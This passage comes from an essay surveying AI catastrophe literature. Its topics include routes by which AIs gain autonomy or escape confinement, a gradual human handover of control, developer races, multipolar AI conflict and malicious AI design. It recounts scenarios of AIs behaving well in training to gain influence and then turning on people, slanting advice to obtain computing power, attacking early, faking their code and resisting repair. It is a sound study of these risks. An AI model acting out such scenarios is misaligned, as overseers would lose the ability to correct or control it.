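Sotala did not do this multiplication, and 324 is a poor measure of how many routes there are. Some combinations are contradictory. A collective takeoff cannot involve only a single AI, because it needs several AIs with different goals and Sotala counted copies with the same goals as one AI. That rules out 1 × 9 × 2 × 1 = 18 combinations. Others overlap, since every AI with a decisive advantage also has a major one. The total also depends on how finely he divided the entries. Counting only the main headings gives four sources of capability and three ways to autonomy, for a total of 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.

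The remaining combinations are also not independent, so if one route becomes available, several others probably do too. Social manipulation appears as both a source of capability and a means of escape, so an AI that is good at persuading people is more likely to succeed at both. A company that underestimates its AI may neglect its confinement and be slow to notice a takeoff.

The combinations also share requirements. Each needs an AI with a source of capability, a way to act on the world and, except where it does harm by accident, a reason to turn against people. Preventing one kind of escape removes 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations and leaves 288. Sotala was right that such a measure is not enough. But giving every AI values that rule out hostility would remove all 324, because the chapter lists no alternatives to the value claim. Sotala gave no probabilities for any of the combinations. He thought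 people would have to assess each route separately, judging how plausible it was and which safeguards would suit it.

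## Why would people hand control to AI systems of their own accord?

In six of the nine ways to autonomy in Sotala's table, people deliberately release the AI. In a seventh, they keep it confined but do whatever it recommends. The idea that people might give up control voluntarily is older than the catalogues. In *Human agency and responsible computing*, Friedman and Kahn (1992) discussed APACHE, a program that advised doctors on treatment. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the argument, doctors who came to trust APACHE might begin to act on its recommendations automatically. The program would then become harder to challenge and might eventually, in effect, dictate clinical decisions, even if no hospital had chosen to give it that power.

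Joy found a version that covered the whole of society in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and discovered only on turning the page that Kurzweil was quoting Kaczynski. Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until nobody could understand the decisions that kept society running. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He expected this to happen without people voluntarily handing over power or machines seizing it. Kaczynski had gravely injured one of Joy's friends, and Joy called his actions criminally insane, but Joy saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis said that the changes would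 come gradually and people would get used to them. Gradual change is reassuring only if the end result is good, because people who get used to each change have little reason to stop the next one.

### Reasons for letting an AI out

In the releases Sotala described, unlike in this drift, somebody decides to remove the restrictions. He thought profit was one likely reason. He argued that a company might do better with an AI in charge, since the AI could handle more information than human managers and would not waste effort on office politics. Once some companies had done this, their competitors would have to follow or lose business. Large, established companies might hesitate because a malfunction could cost them so much, but startups could use autonomous AI to overtake them.

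His evidence that companies would accept the risk was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Financial firms trusted algorithms with enormous sums although they knew such losses were possible. This is good evidence that firms will risk their own money, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed a mistake could kill millions of people. A company that doesn't believe this, though, would see only the financial risk.

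In his later chapter, Sotala added that the law might make it easy to put an AI in charge. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had argued in 2015 that an American could register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that an AI would run it, and then withdraw, and the company would continue to exist with no human in control. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, thought that people could get around rules against ownerless corporations by having several corporations own one another. Someone could give a little money to each of many AI-run companies and risk only that money. If a few of them did well, they would put pressure on ordinary companies to hand control to AIs too.

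LoPucki also supplied most of the argument about crime, a reason for release that Sotala had not included in his 2016 post. If someone tells an AI to maximise profit and the AI decides by itself to break the law, prosecutors might be unable to convict its creator of anything worse than recklessness. LoPucki thought this gap in liability would guarantee that people created AI-run companies. Terrorists would have a further reason, because members of a human group risk their lives when they attack a shopping centre, while an AI-run organisation risks only the money it spends on the attack.

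Some people might release an AI because they thought it was wrong to confine it. The philosopher David Gunkel had asked whether machines could have moral rights. Sotala thought a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and feel that it deserved to act freely, even if the designer knew it could not suffer.

Others might think the AI was safe, either because it was too weak to do harm or because they had succeeded in giving it human values. When Sotala wrote in 2016, AI researchers did not confine their systems, and many of the systems were connected directly to the internet. He thought this was reasonable because those systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He hoped that researchers would introduce safeguards as they got closer, but expected this to depend on how seriously each group took safety. Releasing an AI because it seems to share human values leads to catastrophe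 only if researchers are wrong about its values.

The last reason is desperation, which Sotala took from the economist James Miller. Someone who is dying or losing a war might free an AGI despite knowing that it could be dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a ruler has a 1 percent chance of surviving an illness, and an AGI would have a 10 percent chance of curing him and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. Releasing it would make him ten times as likely to live, which is rational if he cares mainly about his own survival, though terrible for everyone else.

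Sotala did not rank these reasons, but some are more likely to matter than others. Almost every company wants to make money, whereas a release out of desperation or moral conviction requires someone with that motive to control a powerful AI.

### From "in the loop" to "on the loop"

Armed forces have their own reasons to reduce human control. A person "in the loop" must give an order before a robot weapon attacks. A person "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can step in if something goes wrong. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write about machine ethics, reported that the American military wanted to move from the first arrangement to the second. The weapon would then fire if the operator did nothing, instead of holding its fire.

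The campaign group Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that people supervising some automatic defences against missiles and rockets had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala doubted that this was always long enough for a meaningful decision. In his chapter, Sotala gave three reasons for governments to go further, which he took from the philosopher Robert Sparrow:

- Remotely piloted drones depend on communication links that an enemy can jam, and underwater drones would have to operate without them.
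- Air combat is already at the limits of human reaction speed.
- Routine drone flights are so dull that bored operators cause accidents, and training and paying operators is expensive.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over in any field where the stakes are high, opponents compete and speed matters. High-frequency trading already worked this way, because its programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They thought corporate management and fraud detection might follow.

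### Advice that nobody contradicts

An AI may gain control without anyone releasing it, if people come to rely on its advice. Sotala pointed out that official decision-makers may lack the time, intelligence or confidence to check that advice, especially once the AI has a good record. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had noted that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes, and that obeying an AI would protect them even better.

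A small calculation shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose an official who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong suffers 10 units of blame, while one who follows bad advice suffers only 1. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong. The official who wants to avoid blame will override it only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. An official who thinks the AI is probably wrong may still do what it recommends. These figures are also invented, but any difference in blame has an effect in the same direction.

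People already defer to much simpler systems. Sotala's examples, taken from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, include statistical models that school authorities used to fire teachers and courts used to give some criminals longer sentences. Some of the people involved doubted the results and could suggest why they were wrong, but accepted them unless they could prove the error. Mary Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer that seems to be a legitimate authority can become a "moral buffer" between its users and the harm they do, weakening their sense of responsibility. A military example is a robot that locates snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust it, their control over whom to shoot is only a formality, even before the robot is given its own gun.

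The teachers and criminals suffered from ordinary errors. For this route to lead further, the advice must push events in a harmful direction, and Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested how that could happen even if the AI isn't hostile. An AI that only answers questions might still have a reason to get more computing power, since this would help it answer more accurately. It could slant its answers to get that power if it expected to gain accuracy in the long run.

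### Why a box is not enough

Confinement is meant to stop an AI from escaping, but as Sotala noted, it also requires that the people in charge want to keep the AI confined. This must be true of every group that can build a dangerous AI. If there are ten such groups, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its AI confined, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Competition would probably lower that chance, because each release gives the other groups a reason to release their own AIs. Even if all ten AIs stay confined, the owners may still do what the AIs tell them.

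This defeats the reply, but it does not show that a catastrophe will follow. People could benefit from handing control to an AI that shares their values and that they can replace whenever they like. The handover could become a catastrophe if the AIs in charge pursue goals that harm people, or if people lose the ability to reverse it. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that as AGIs made more decisions, replacing them would become ever more difficult, even if they stopped being obedient. People might rely on an AGI so heavily that they could no longer reset or modify it.

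These two conditions are most dangerous together. While people can still switch the AIs off, a value failure may be only an expensive accident, as Knight Capital's software fault was, unless the damage happens too fast for them to stop it. If people can no longer take back control but the AIs look after everyone well, the result is not a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's sense, though it could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's.

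### Christiano and *Gradual Disempowerment*

Sotala's chapter did not explain the value failure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, offered an explanation in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Machine learning works best when people can measure success. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, or to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. As companies and governments hand over more work to such systems, society gets better at reaching measurable targets and people slowly lose the ability to steer it towards anything else, even if no AI rebels.

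Christiano also described a more sudden ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, because such systems can perform well in training by behaving as people want. They would keep behaving well while that helped them gain influence. Then, during a war or some other shock, many of them might fail or turn against people at once, when society had become too dependent on automation to recover. Christiano's post therefore includes both things a gradual handover needs to become a catastrophe, dependence on automation and systems that turn against people, though the second rests on a guess about what training would produce.

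*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argued that the slow loss of human influence could be an existential catastrophe even without openly hostile AI or any single transformative advance. The paper focused more on institutions than on individual AIs. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. Once AIs can replace people in these roles at lower cost, that incentive weakens. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

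Sotala and Yampolskiy had already covered the economic part of this worry in their survey, quoting the economic historian Gregory Clark on horses. After the internal combustion engine arrived, every horse could still have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might lose their political influence along with their wages, and with it the means of correcting the problem.

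One objection is that people can take back the tasks they have delegated. A company that regrets replacing its accountants with an AI can hire accountants again. This objection is strong while the handover is limited and enough people still have the skills, but it weakens as those people retire and the company's competitors get used to the AI's lower costs. Kaczynski's remark about suicide describes only the last stage of this process, and nobody has shown when the process becomes irreversible. Chin expected that much of the work of managing this risk would have to be done after AI had spread, by controlling how society integrates it and making sure people can still meet their needs. That approach assumes the process stays reversible for quite a long time.

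The owners of AI systems will probably want to stay in control of them, but they may fail, just as Knight Capital's owners failed to prevent a $440 million loss. LoPucki's ownerless companies would have nobody with an interest in keeping control. Sotala and Yampolskiy also imagined AGIs that respected property rights but used a series of bad trades to trick people into giving up nearly everything they owned.

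Even if the owners kept control of their machines, other people would not necessarily benefit. Kaczynski considered this case in the second half of the passage that Joy quoted. He thought power would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed other people's work. The elite might kill them, persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought governments could tax the robot industries and support people in great comfort, "perhaps for a long while". This is the best answer to the economic worry, but it depends on governments still acting for their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think they could gradually stop doing so.

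*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism applies to Kulveit and colleagues, whose account requires AI to keep improving, however slowly, until it can replace people in most of the roles in which companies and governments need them. If progress stopped before then, people could still have some influence by striking, voting and withholding their taxes.

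## What did the catalogues say about many AIs in competition?

Besides describing how competition pushes companies and armies to hand control to AI, the catalogues made two larger claims about it. They said that competition among developers makes a dangerous AI more likely, because a team that takes its time may lose. They also said that competition among the AIs themselves could end in catastrophe, even if each AI did exactly what its maker wanted. Better safety work by every developer would address the first danger but not the second.

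### Developers who race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the claim about developers into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

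A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, the teams are almost equally able, and the one that skimps most on safety wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and a win is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. Gain and loss balance when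 s = ½, which makes the risk of disaster 50 percent. In general,

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

with a maximum of 1. Five teams would choose s = 0.2, and the risk would be 80 percent. A team's own carelessness costs it something only when it wins, which now happens one time in five, while cutting corners improves its chance of winning as much as before.

The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. They give these risks of disaster for some sample values:

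| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the risk. Surprisingly, information raises it, and in every row the risk is lowest when teams are ignorant. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except in the last two rows, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. There, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

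Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that funders could favour kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities would often help too, but it would make it harder for teams to trust one another. In their model, two teams that know only their own capability, with µ = 1, face a risk of about one in three even when enmity is close to zero, because a team that took more care would let a less able and less careful rival win.

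These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, and there is one race with one winner. Teams would be under less pressure to skimp on precautions if customers refused to buy unsafe products or if the second team to finish also did well.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) listed the precautions that developers in a race would be most likely to neglect. They might spend less on safety research, refuse delays for testing, and avoid any method of control that needs extra computing power or makes the AI perform worse.

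### One AI or many

The race model ends when the first AI is finished. In his 2016 post on the number of AIs, Sotala doubted that one group could keep its lead for long in such a competitive field. He thought a group might do so if the key discovery was very hard to guess, if only a few organisations could afford the hardware, or if governments allowed only certain groups to build AI. A takeoff lasting only a few months would also favour a single AI. Successful confinement would make several AIs more likely, since rivals could catch up while the first AI was confined.

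Bostrom used the term "multipolar scenario" for a future in which no single agent takes over the world. The dangers below mostly require AIs, or owners, with different goals, because Sotala counted AIs that share all their goals as a single AI.

### Bostrom's multipolar economy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked what would happen if cheap machines that could replace people spread quickly, governments regulated little, and property rights held. *Superintelligence 17*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists the results. A worker's wage would fall to roughly the price of a machine that could do the job, perhaps less than a person needs to live on. The owners of capital (which includes the AIs) would receive all the income, which would be very large. Everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution.

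Bostrom too compared workers to horses, in a passage that the blog Afflictor reprinted. He accepted the premise of a common objection, that machines have raised wages for two centuries, but noted that carriages and ploughs had also made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced the animals. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Most of the remaining horses survive because people like riding and racing them. Similarly, some customers might keep paying for human musicians or handmade goods, though Bostrom could not say how many.

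The reading group's summary quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who disagreed. He expected smart machines always to work alongside people, though not the same people as before. Those who were good at working with the machines would grow rich and employ others as coaches, companions and servants. This is plausible while machines are worse than people at something the rich want to buy, but Bostrom was asking about a time when no such thing remains.

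Population growth is a separate pressure, because a program can copy itself in moments. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy doubles every year, the number of digital minds doubles every month, and all the minds share one pool of income. After a year there are 2¹² = 4,096 times as many minds and twice as much income, so each mind gets 1/2,048 of what it had. Bostrom thought parents could prevent this if they had to provide for their offspring from their own wealth. One member of the reading group suggested that settling space would let everyone stay ahead. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially and so will always overtake it.

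The digital minds might also fare badly. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the summary of the next part of the chapter, employers might find it convenient to copy a mind for one task and delete it afterwards. Competition would favour minds that liked working all the time. Eventually it might favour minds with no conscious experience at all, if those earned more, and an advanced civilisation would then carry on with nobody to benefit from it. Like the erosion of values in Bostrom's 2002 appendix, this outcome would arise without anyone choosing it, as each employer and each mind did only what paid.

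According to the same summary, people probably would not become poor. Those with some investments should do very well, as long as nobody takes their property or tricks them out of it and their population does not grow too fast. But this conclusion depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that property rights hold, which is hardest to defend when the owners are weaker and slower than the machines they own.

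The economist Robin Hanson, who thought a multipolar future was more likely, objected to the pessimism about it. He compared people who reject a future of digital minds to parents who disown a child, and he advised them to look closely at how such minds would live before deciding. His advice addresses whether the outcome is bad, but it does not help people whose wages have collapsed.

### AIs that trade with one another

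Some writers hoped that trade would protect people. Magnus Vinding argued that a lone human is hardly more capable than a lone chimpanzee, and that human power comes from millions of people sharing knowledge and tools. He concluded that an AI as clever as one person would be far weaker than society and would do best to cooperate with it. J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology and machine ethics, similarly argued that an AI trying to improve every part of itself alone would fall behind the rest of the economy, so it should do what it does best and buy everything else.

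Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, accepted much of this but thought it only delayed the danger. An hour of a human colleague's work would feel like six weeks to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so such a mind would rather deal with other AIs. Hall himself imagined a network of AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months, and thought people could not supervise it in real time. Such growth is the collective takeoff in Sotala's list of sources of capability.

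Vinding also argued that much of the know-how that keeps an economy running has never been written down. Sotala replied that such knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI was getting good at, and that firms would reorganize their work to suit the machines. Amazon, for example, had already arranged its warehouses by an algorithm whose logic made little sense to the staff. Physical work is a stronger obstacle. Sotala conceded that AIs might as well order manufactured goods from people, and one of his readers thought that slow factories and transport could stretch a takeoff over decades. That would give people time to respond, but only while the factories still needed them.

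Turchin and Denkenberger described an extreme case of the idea, which they called the ascending non-human economy after an essay by Alexander. In a fully automated economy, a mine could sell ore to a robot factory that sold robots to the mine, and this could continue indefinitely with no person buying anything. They described this as a superintelligence made by market forces, with no agent in charge, that could gradually push people out of existence. They thought competition law and welfare states kept capitalism from doing this for the present.

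### Early attacks and wars

Rival AIs may also have a reason to fight. Sotala thought that fear of rivals, which drives his desperate AIs to attack, could also make a much stronger AI attack sooner. In an invented example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover grows each year, but each year a rival has a 60 percent chance of taking over first.

| Year in which the AI attacks | Chance that the attack works | Chance that no rival has won yet | Overall chance |
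|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 3 | 60% | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 6% | 6% |

The AI would wait until the fourth year if it had no rivals, but with rivals it does best to attack in the second, even though the attack will probably fail. If a rival had an 80 percent chance of success each year, the AI would do best to attack at once. Each AI that reasons this way gives the others more reason to act early. Sotala added that an AI might turn on its makers for a smaller gain, such as enough independence to resist stronger AIs later.

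Turchin and Denkenberger gave a reason to expect the reverse. An AI that escapes has to hide, and if its owners still have its code, they can send a copy to hunt it. An AI that works with its owners avoids these problems and can grow faster. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that such an AI could still turn on people later, when it had more power. Early attacks are therefore most likely from AIs whose owners will not let them grow or are about to replace them.

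If several AIs survived, Turchin and Denkenberger expected them either to share the world or to fight until one AI or a small group controlled it. They might fight through hacking, economic attrition or weapons. Open war would be the worst for people because its side effects could cover the whole planet, like the fallout and nuclear winter from a war between superpowers.

AIs with good intentions could still go to war. An AI that cared only about people and one that cared about every living thing could each regard the other as evil. Christians fought one another during the Reformation even though they shared most of their beliefs. Researchers at MIRI had hoped that such AIs could show one another their source code and merge their goals, but Turchin and Denkenberger answered that an AI could fake its code.

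### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

The case for having many AIs is that an AI trying to take over would face opponents as strong as itself. A reader of Sotala's 2017 post imagined a police force of narrow AIs, perhaps one in every computer, that would have years of practice against viruses and hacked systems before any AI began to improve itself. The self-improving AI would also lack the speed advantage that the first AI would have in an unprepared world. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one member proposed copying a nearly finished superintelligence so that the copies would compete and learn to tolerate others, including people.

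Sotala was unconvinced. He saw no reason why people would escape the crossfire, and he thought superintelligent agents would be more likely to play people against each other than to be played against each other by people. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* lists a later post in which Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs with conflicting goals would ally against people. The AIs could bargain with one another over resources that people currently hold, and a balance of power among them protects people only if at least one of them needs or cares about people.

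The checks may also fail together if the monitoring AIs are copies with the same blind spot. The narrow police would at least have no goals of their own to bargain over, but someone would have to keep them ahead of the AIs they watched.

### Work on multi-agent risk after 2019

Later writers kept the idea of a race, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn extended it from developers to governments. Countries that protected digital workers from mistreatment, for instance, could lose business to countries that did not, so all of them might drop the protection. A race between governments could also cause a war before anyone finishes it, a danger that the 2013 model leaves out. A government that expects superintelligence to give its enemy a decisive military advantage has a reason to sabotage or bomb the enemy's project.

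Many of the earlier stories needed an AI with bad goals, and the larger change was that writers began to look for the fault elsewhere. GreaterWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* includes a post by Jesse Clifton (2020) on AIs that might fail to settle on the same solution to a conflict. Two AIs can each serve their owners faithfully and both want a deal, yet if one thinks its fair share of the disputed resources is 60 percent and the other thinks its own is 50 percent, their claims add up to 110 percent. If both have committed themselves to fight over an unfair offer, they will fight.

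Andrew Critch (2021) described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same result whichever agents take part. In his example, which resembles the ascending economy, companies automate their management and trade with one another ever faster, until they are using up the water and air that people need. Fixing any one company's AI would not help, because a less scrupulous competitor would take its place. Kulveit and colleagues' account of people losing influence over their institutions follows the same line of thought.

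Whether one AI or many would be safer remained in dispute. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post written when many forecasters expected AGI within two to five years, complains that most scenarios in which it arrives that soon still involve a single project under government control or a single AI that breaks out. Bostrom and colleagues, by contrast, thought that if countries could not learn to coordinate, it might be better to choose a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. That would end the competition, but everyone else would then depend on that actor's values and competence, as they do in Bostrom's 2002 scenario of a small group that rules through the first superintelligence.

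## What did the catalogues say about people who build or use AI to do harm?

The developers in the race model want their AI to work, and they neglect safety only because a rival might win. Most early writing on AI risk assumed developers like these. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of disasters included the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, but the danger it listed for superintelligence was that its makers might program it badly. Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote in *Unethical Research* (2016) that they knew of hundreds of published papers on how to make a machine safe, but none on how someone might make a malevolent one.

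The standard story partly explains the omission. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, their intentions hardly matter. Malice matters more if the AI obeys, or if it is too weak to take over but strong enough to make an attacker more dangerous. Bostrom gave an early example of the first case, in which a small group rules the world through the first superintelligence. Goertzel worried about the second, in which people use early AGIs for mass destruction.

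### Yampolskiy's argument

One column of the 2015 matrix covers deliberate harm, which Yampolskiy thought mattered most. Someone who sets out to build a dangerous AI can also include every other kind of fault, so he considered such an AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

His other argument was a reply to critics who said that the supposed dangers of future AIs were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in the finished systems. Engineers might fix accidental flaws before release, but they would not fix flaws they had put there on purpose. Yampolskiy concluded that AI safety would still matter, as a branch of cybersecurity, even if the critics were right about accidents.

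The reply works, but it defends only part of what the critics attacked. Research on giving AIs the right goals does not stop a person who refuses to use it. Yampolskiy's argument supports other measures, such as securing software and passing criminal laws. He thought very little could be done until the law treated the deliberate creation of a malevolent AI as a crime. Lawmakers would then have to distinguish such an AI from a more effective weapon. This would be awkward, because by his account the main examples of software that was dangerous by design were robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons, and armed forces funded most AI researchers.

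He also expected companies to sell off-the-shelf AI with what he called a "just add goals" architecture, so a buyer with bad intentions would not have to build anything. Someone could turn even an AI with good values into a weapon by lying to it or threatening a person it cared about.

### Does intent add danger?

The first argument shows only that the worst AI someone could build on purpose is at least as bad as the worst one that could arise by accident, not that anyone will build such an AI. In a popular article a year later, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy (2016) made the stronger claim that purposeful design is "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". This is plausible, since malicious programmers make mistakes too, but some of their mistakes will stop the AI from working.

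Of the two things a catastrophe needs in Sotala's argument, a capable AI and harmful values, a malicious maker supplies only the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-meaning laboratory has a 20 percent chance of building an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance of getting its goals badly wrong if it does. A malicious group is certain to choose harmful goals but has only a 1 percent chance of building such an AI:

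laboratory: 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent

malicious group: 0.01 × 1 = 1 percent.

The laboratory is the greater danger here. But if twenty such groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The number of people who might try therefore matters a great deal, as Pistono and Yampolskiy emphasised, and it will rise if capable AI becomes cheap.

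A well-meaning maker who notices that an AI is doing harm will usually try to switch it off and repair it, but a malicious one will hide the harm, keep the AI running, and try again if the attempt fails. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected malicious makers to equip their AIs to resist anyone who tried to repair them. An attacker also looks for the weakest defences, whereas an accident happens wherever the fault is.

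On the other hand, most malicious people want to stay in control of their AI. A dictator who wants an obedient AI faces the same technical problem as the laboratory, and if nobody can solve it, his AI may act against him too. If researchers do solve it, he can use the solution. Progress on making AIs do what people want would then reduce the danger of accidents and leave misuse as a larger share of the remaining danger.

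Malice and carelessness are also harder to separate than the matrix suggests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a research team that openly releases an AI with biological skills because it could speed up research and save lives. Someone who had no part in designing the AI might then adapt it to develop a bioweapon.

### *Unethical Research*

Pistono and Yampolskiy defended their subject by comparing it to computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses in software as well as ways to protect it. They thought this exchange kept attackers and defenders in balance, and that AI safety had no equivalent.

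Pistono and Yampolskiy named eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI: armed forces, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, hackers, doomsday cults, people who want to die, psychopaths seeking fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. Few of these want mass death for its own sake. Most want power, money or attention and would accept harm to others to get it. The deniers are careless, since they would be trying to prove that AI is safe. The list therefore suggests that an AI built to destroy humanity would be rare, and that an AI built to give one group an advantage would be much more common.

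They discussed two warning signs at length. One is the lack of an expert board to review research proposals and stop or slow those that might lead to AGI. They expected people with bad intentions to oppose such a board, for instance by making the danger look more disputed than it was. They compared this to the public arguments over evolution and climate change. A single country could also defeat an international agreement by staying outside it.

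The other sign is secrecy. Outsiders cannot inspect a project's closed code, and the project can cite trade secrets or "national security" to avoid questions. But Pistono and Yampolskiy admitted that open code could help people with little skill turn a safe AI into a dangerous one. They leaned towards openness, arguing that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to abuse it, but said the solution was unclear.

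Neither sign would help much in finding malicious projects. Suppose that one project in a thousand is malicious, that all malicious projects are secret, and that half of the others are too. About 500 of every thousand projects are then secret, and only one of those is malicious. The signs are more useful as a list of conditions in which either malice or a mistake could go unnoticed. Pistono and Yampolskiy used them this way when they described both as "design mistakes", alongside releasing a system to the internet without testing and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure.

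In their account of what would happen next, the AI hides behind ordinary companies, gains economic and political influence, and avoids open force because people would notice it. By this point the malicious human no longer plays a part, and the story is close to the standard one about an AI with goals of its own.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) focused on human attackers in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Yampolskiy and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They left out threats without a malicious actor, such as mass unemployment and races between developers, and sorted the remaining threats into three domains.

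| Domain | Existing attacks that AI could expand | New attacks that AI could make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Hacking and fraud that need a lot of skilled work | Impersonation with synthetic speech; attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems |
| Physical security | Attacks with drones and other machines | Swarms too large for people to steer; attacks that make self-driving cars crash |
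| Political security | Surveillance, propaganda and faked videos | Manipulation based on analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

Across these domains they expected three changes. First, existing threats would grow, because AI can do work that previously needed skilled people. More people could carry out attacks, and they could attack more often and choose more targets. Second, new threats would appear, either because AI can do things that no person can or because attackers can exploit weaknesses in defenders' AI systems. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

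Fraud by email shows how the first and third changes are connected. A criminal can send many identical messages, which rarely work, or research each target and write personal ones, which work better but take time. Suppose 10,000 identical messages catch one reader in a thousand, and 100 personal messages catch one in ten. Either method produces ten victims. If software can write 10,000 personal messages that work as well as the criminal's own, there are 1,000 victims.

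Brundage and colleagues used a fictional police report to show how hard attacks can be to trace. A cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the identical robots in a government ministry and kills the finance minister. Investigators find the shop that sold it, but the buyer paid in cash and they have no other leads. An attacker who need not be present or see the victim may also be more willing to kill.

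They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work can serve harmful as well as good purposes, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee misuse.
- The field should borrow good practices from older ones such as computer security, where organisations pay teams to attack their own systems.
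- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

These recommendations mostly concern who should talk to whom. Brundage and colleagues considered their report exploratory, so they presented more concrete measures, such as monitoring the supply of computer hardware, as questions for research.

Brundage and colleagues looked for attacks that were likely to happen soon, whereas the catalogues about superintelligence focused on the largest possible harms. None of the scenarios from Brundage and colleagues comes close to ten million deaths. They thought the most massive harms, such as an attack on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely, because governments and large companies would be the first to protect themselves. Individuals, small firms and poor countries would be more exposed. The AI in these scenarios has no goals of its own, so the defences are mostly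 those that societies already use against criminals. Only in their conclusion did they consider future, highly capable systems that anyone could give new goals, and they used almost the same phrase as Yampolskiy: "just add your own goals".

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, connects the two approaches. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that antivirus companies might keep up with narrow AI viruses if the threat grew gradually, but that a surprise attack on many systems at once could cause a global catastrophe. They also described how narrow AI, without superintelligence, might give an already very strong state a decisive advantage, for example by improving a nuclear power's intelligence service or speeding up its work on new weapons.

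### Should anyone publish such lists?

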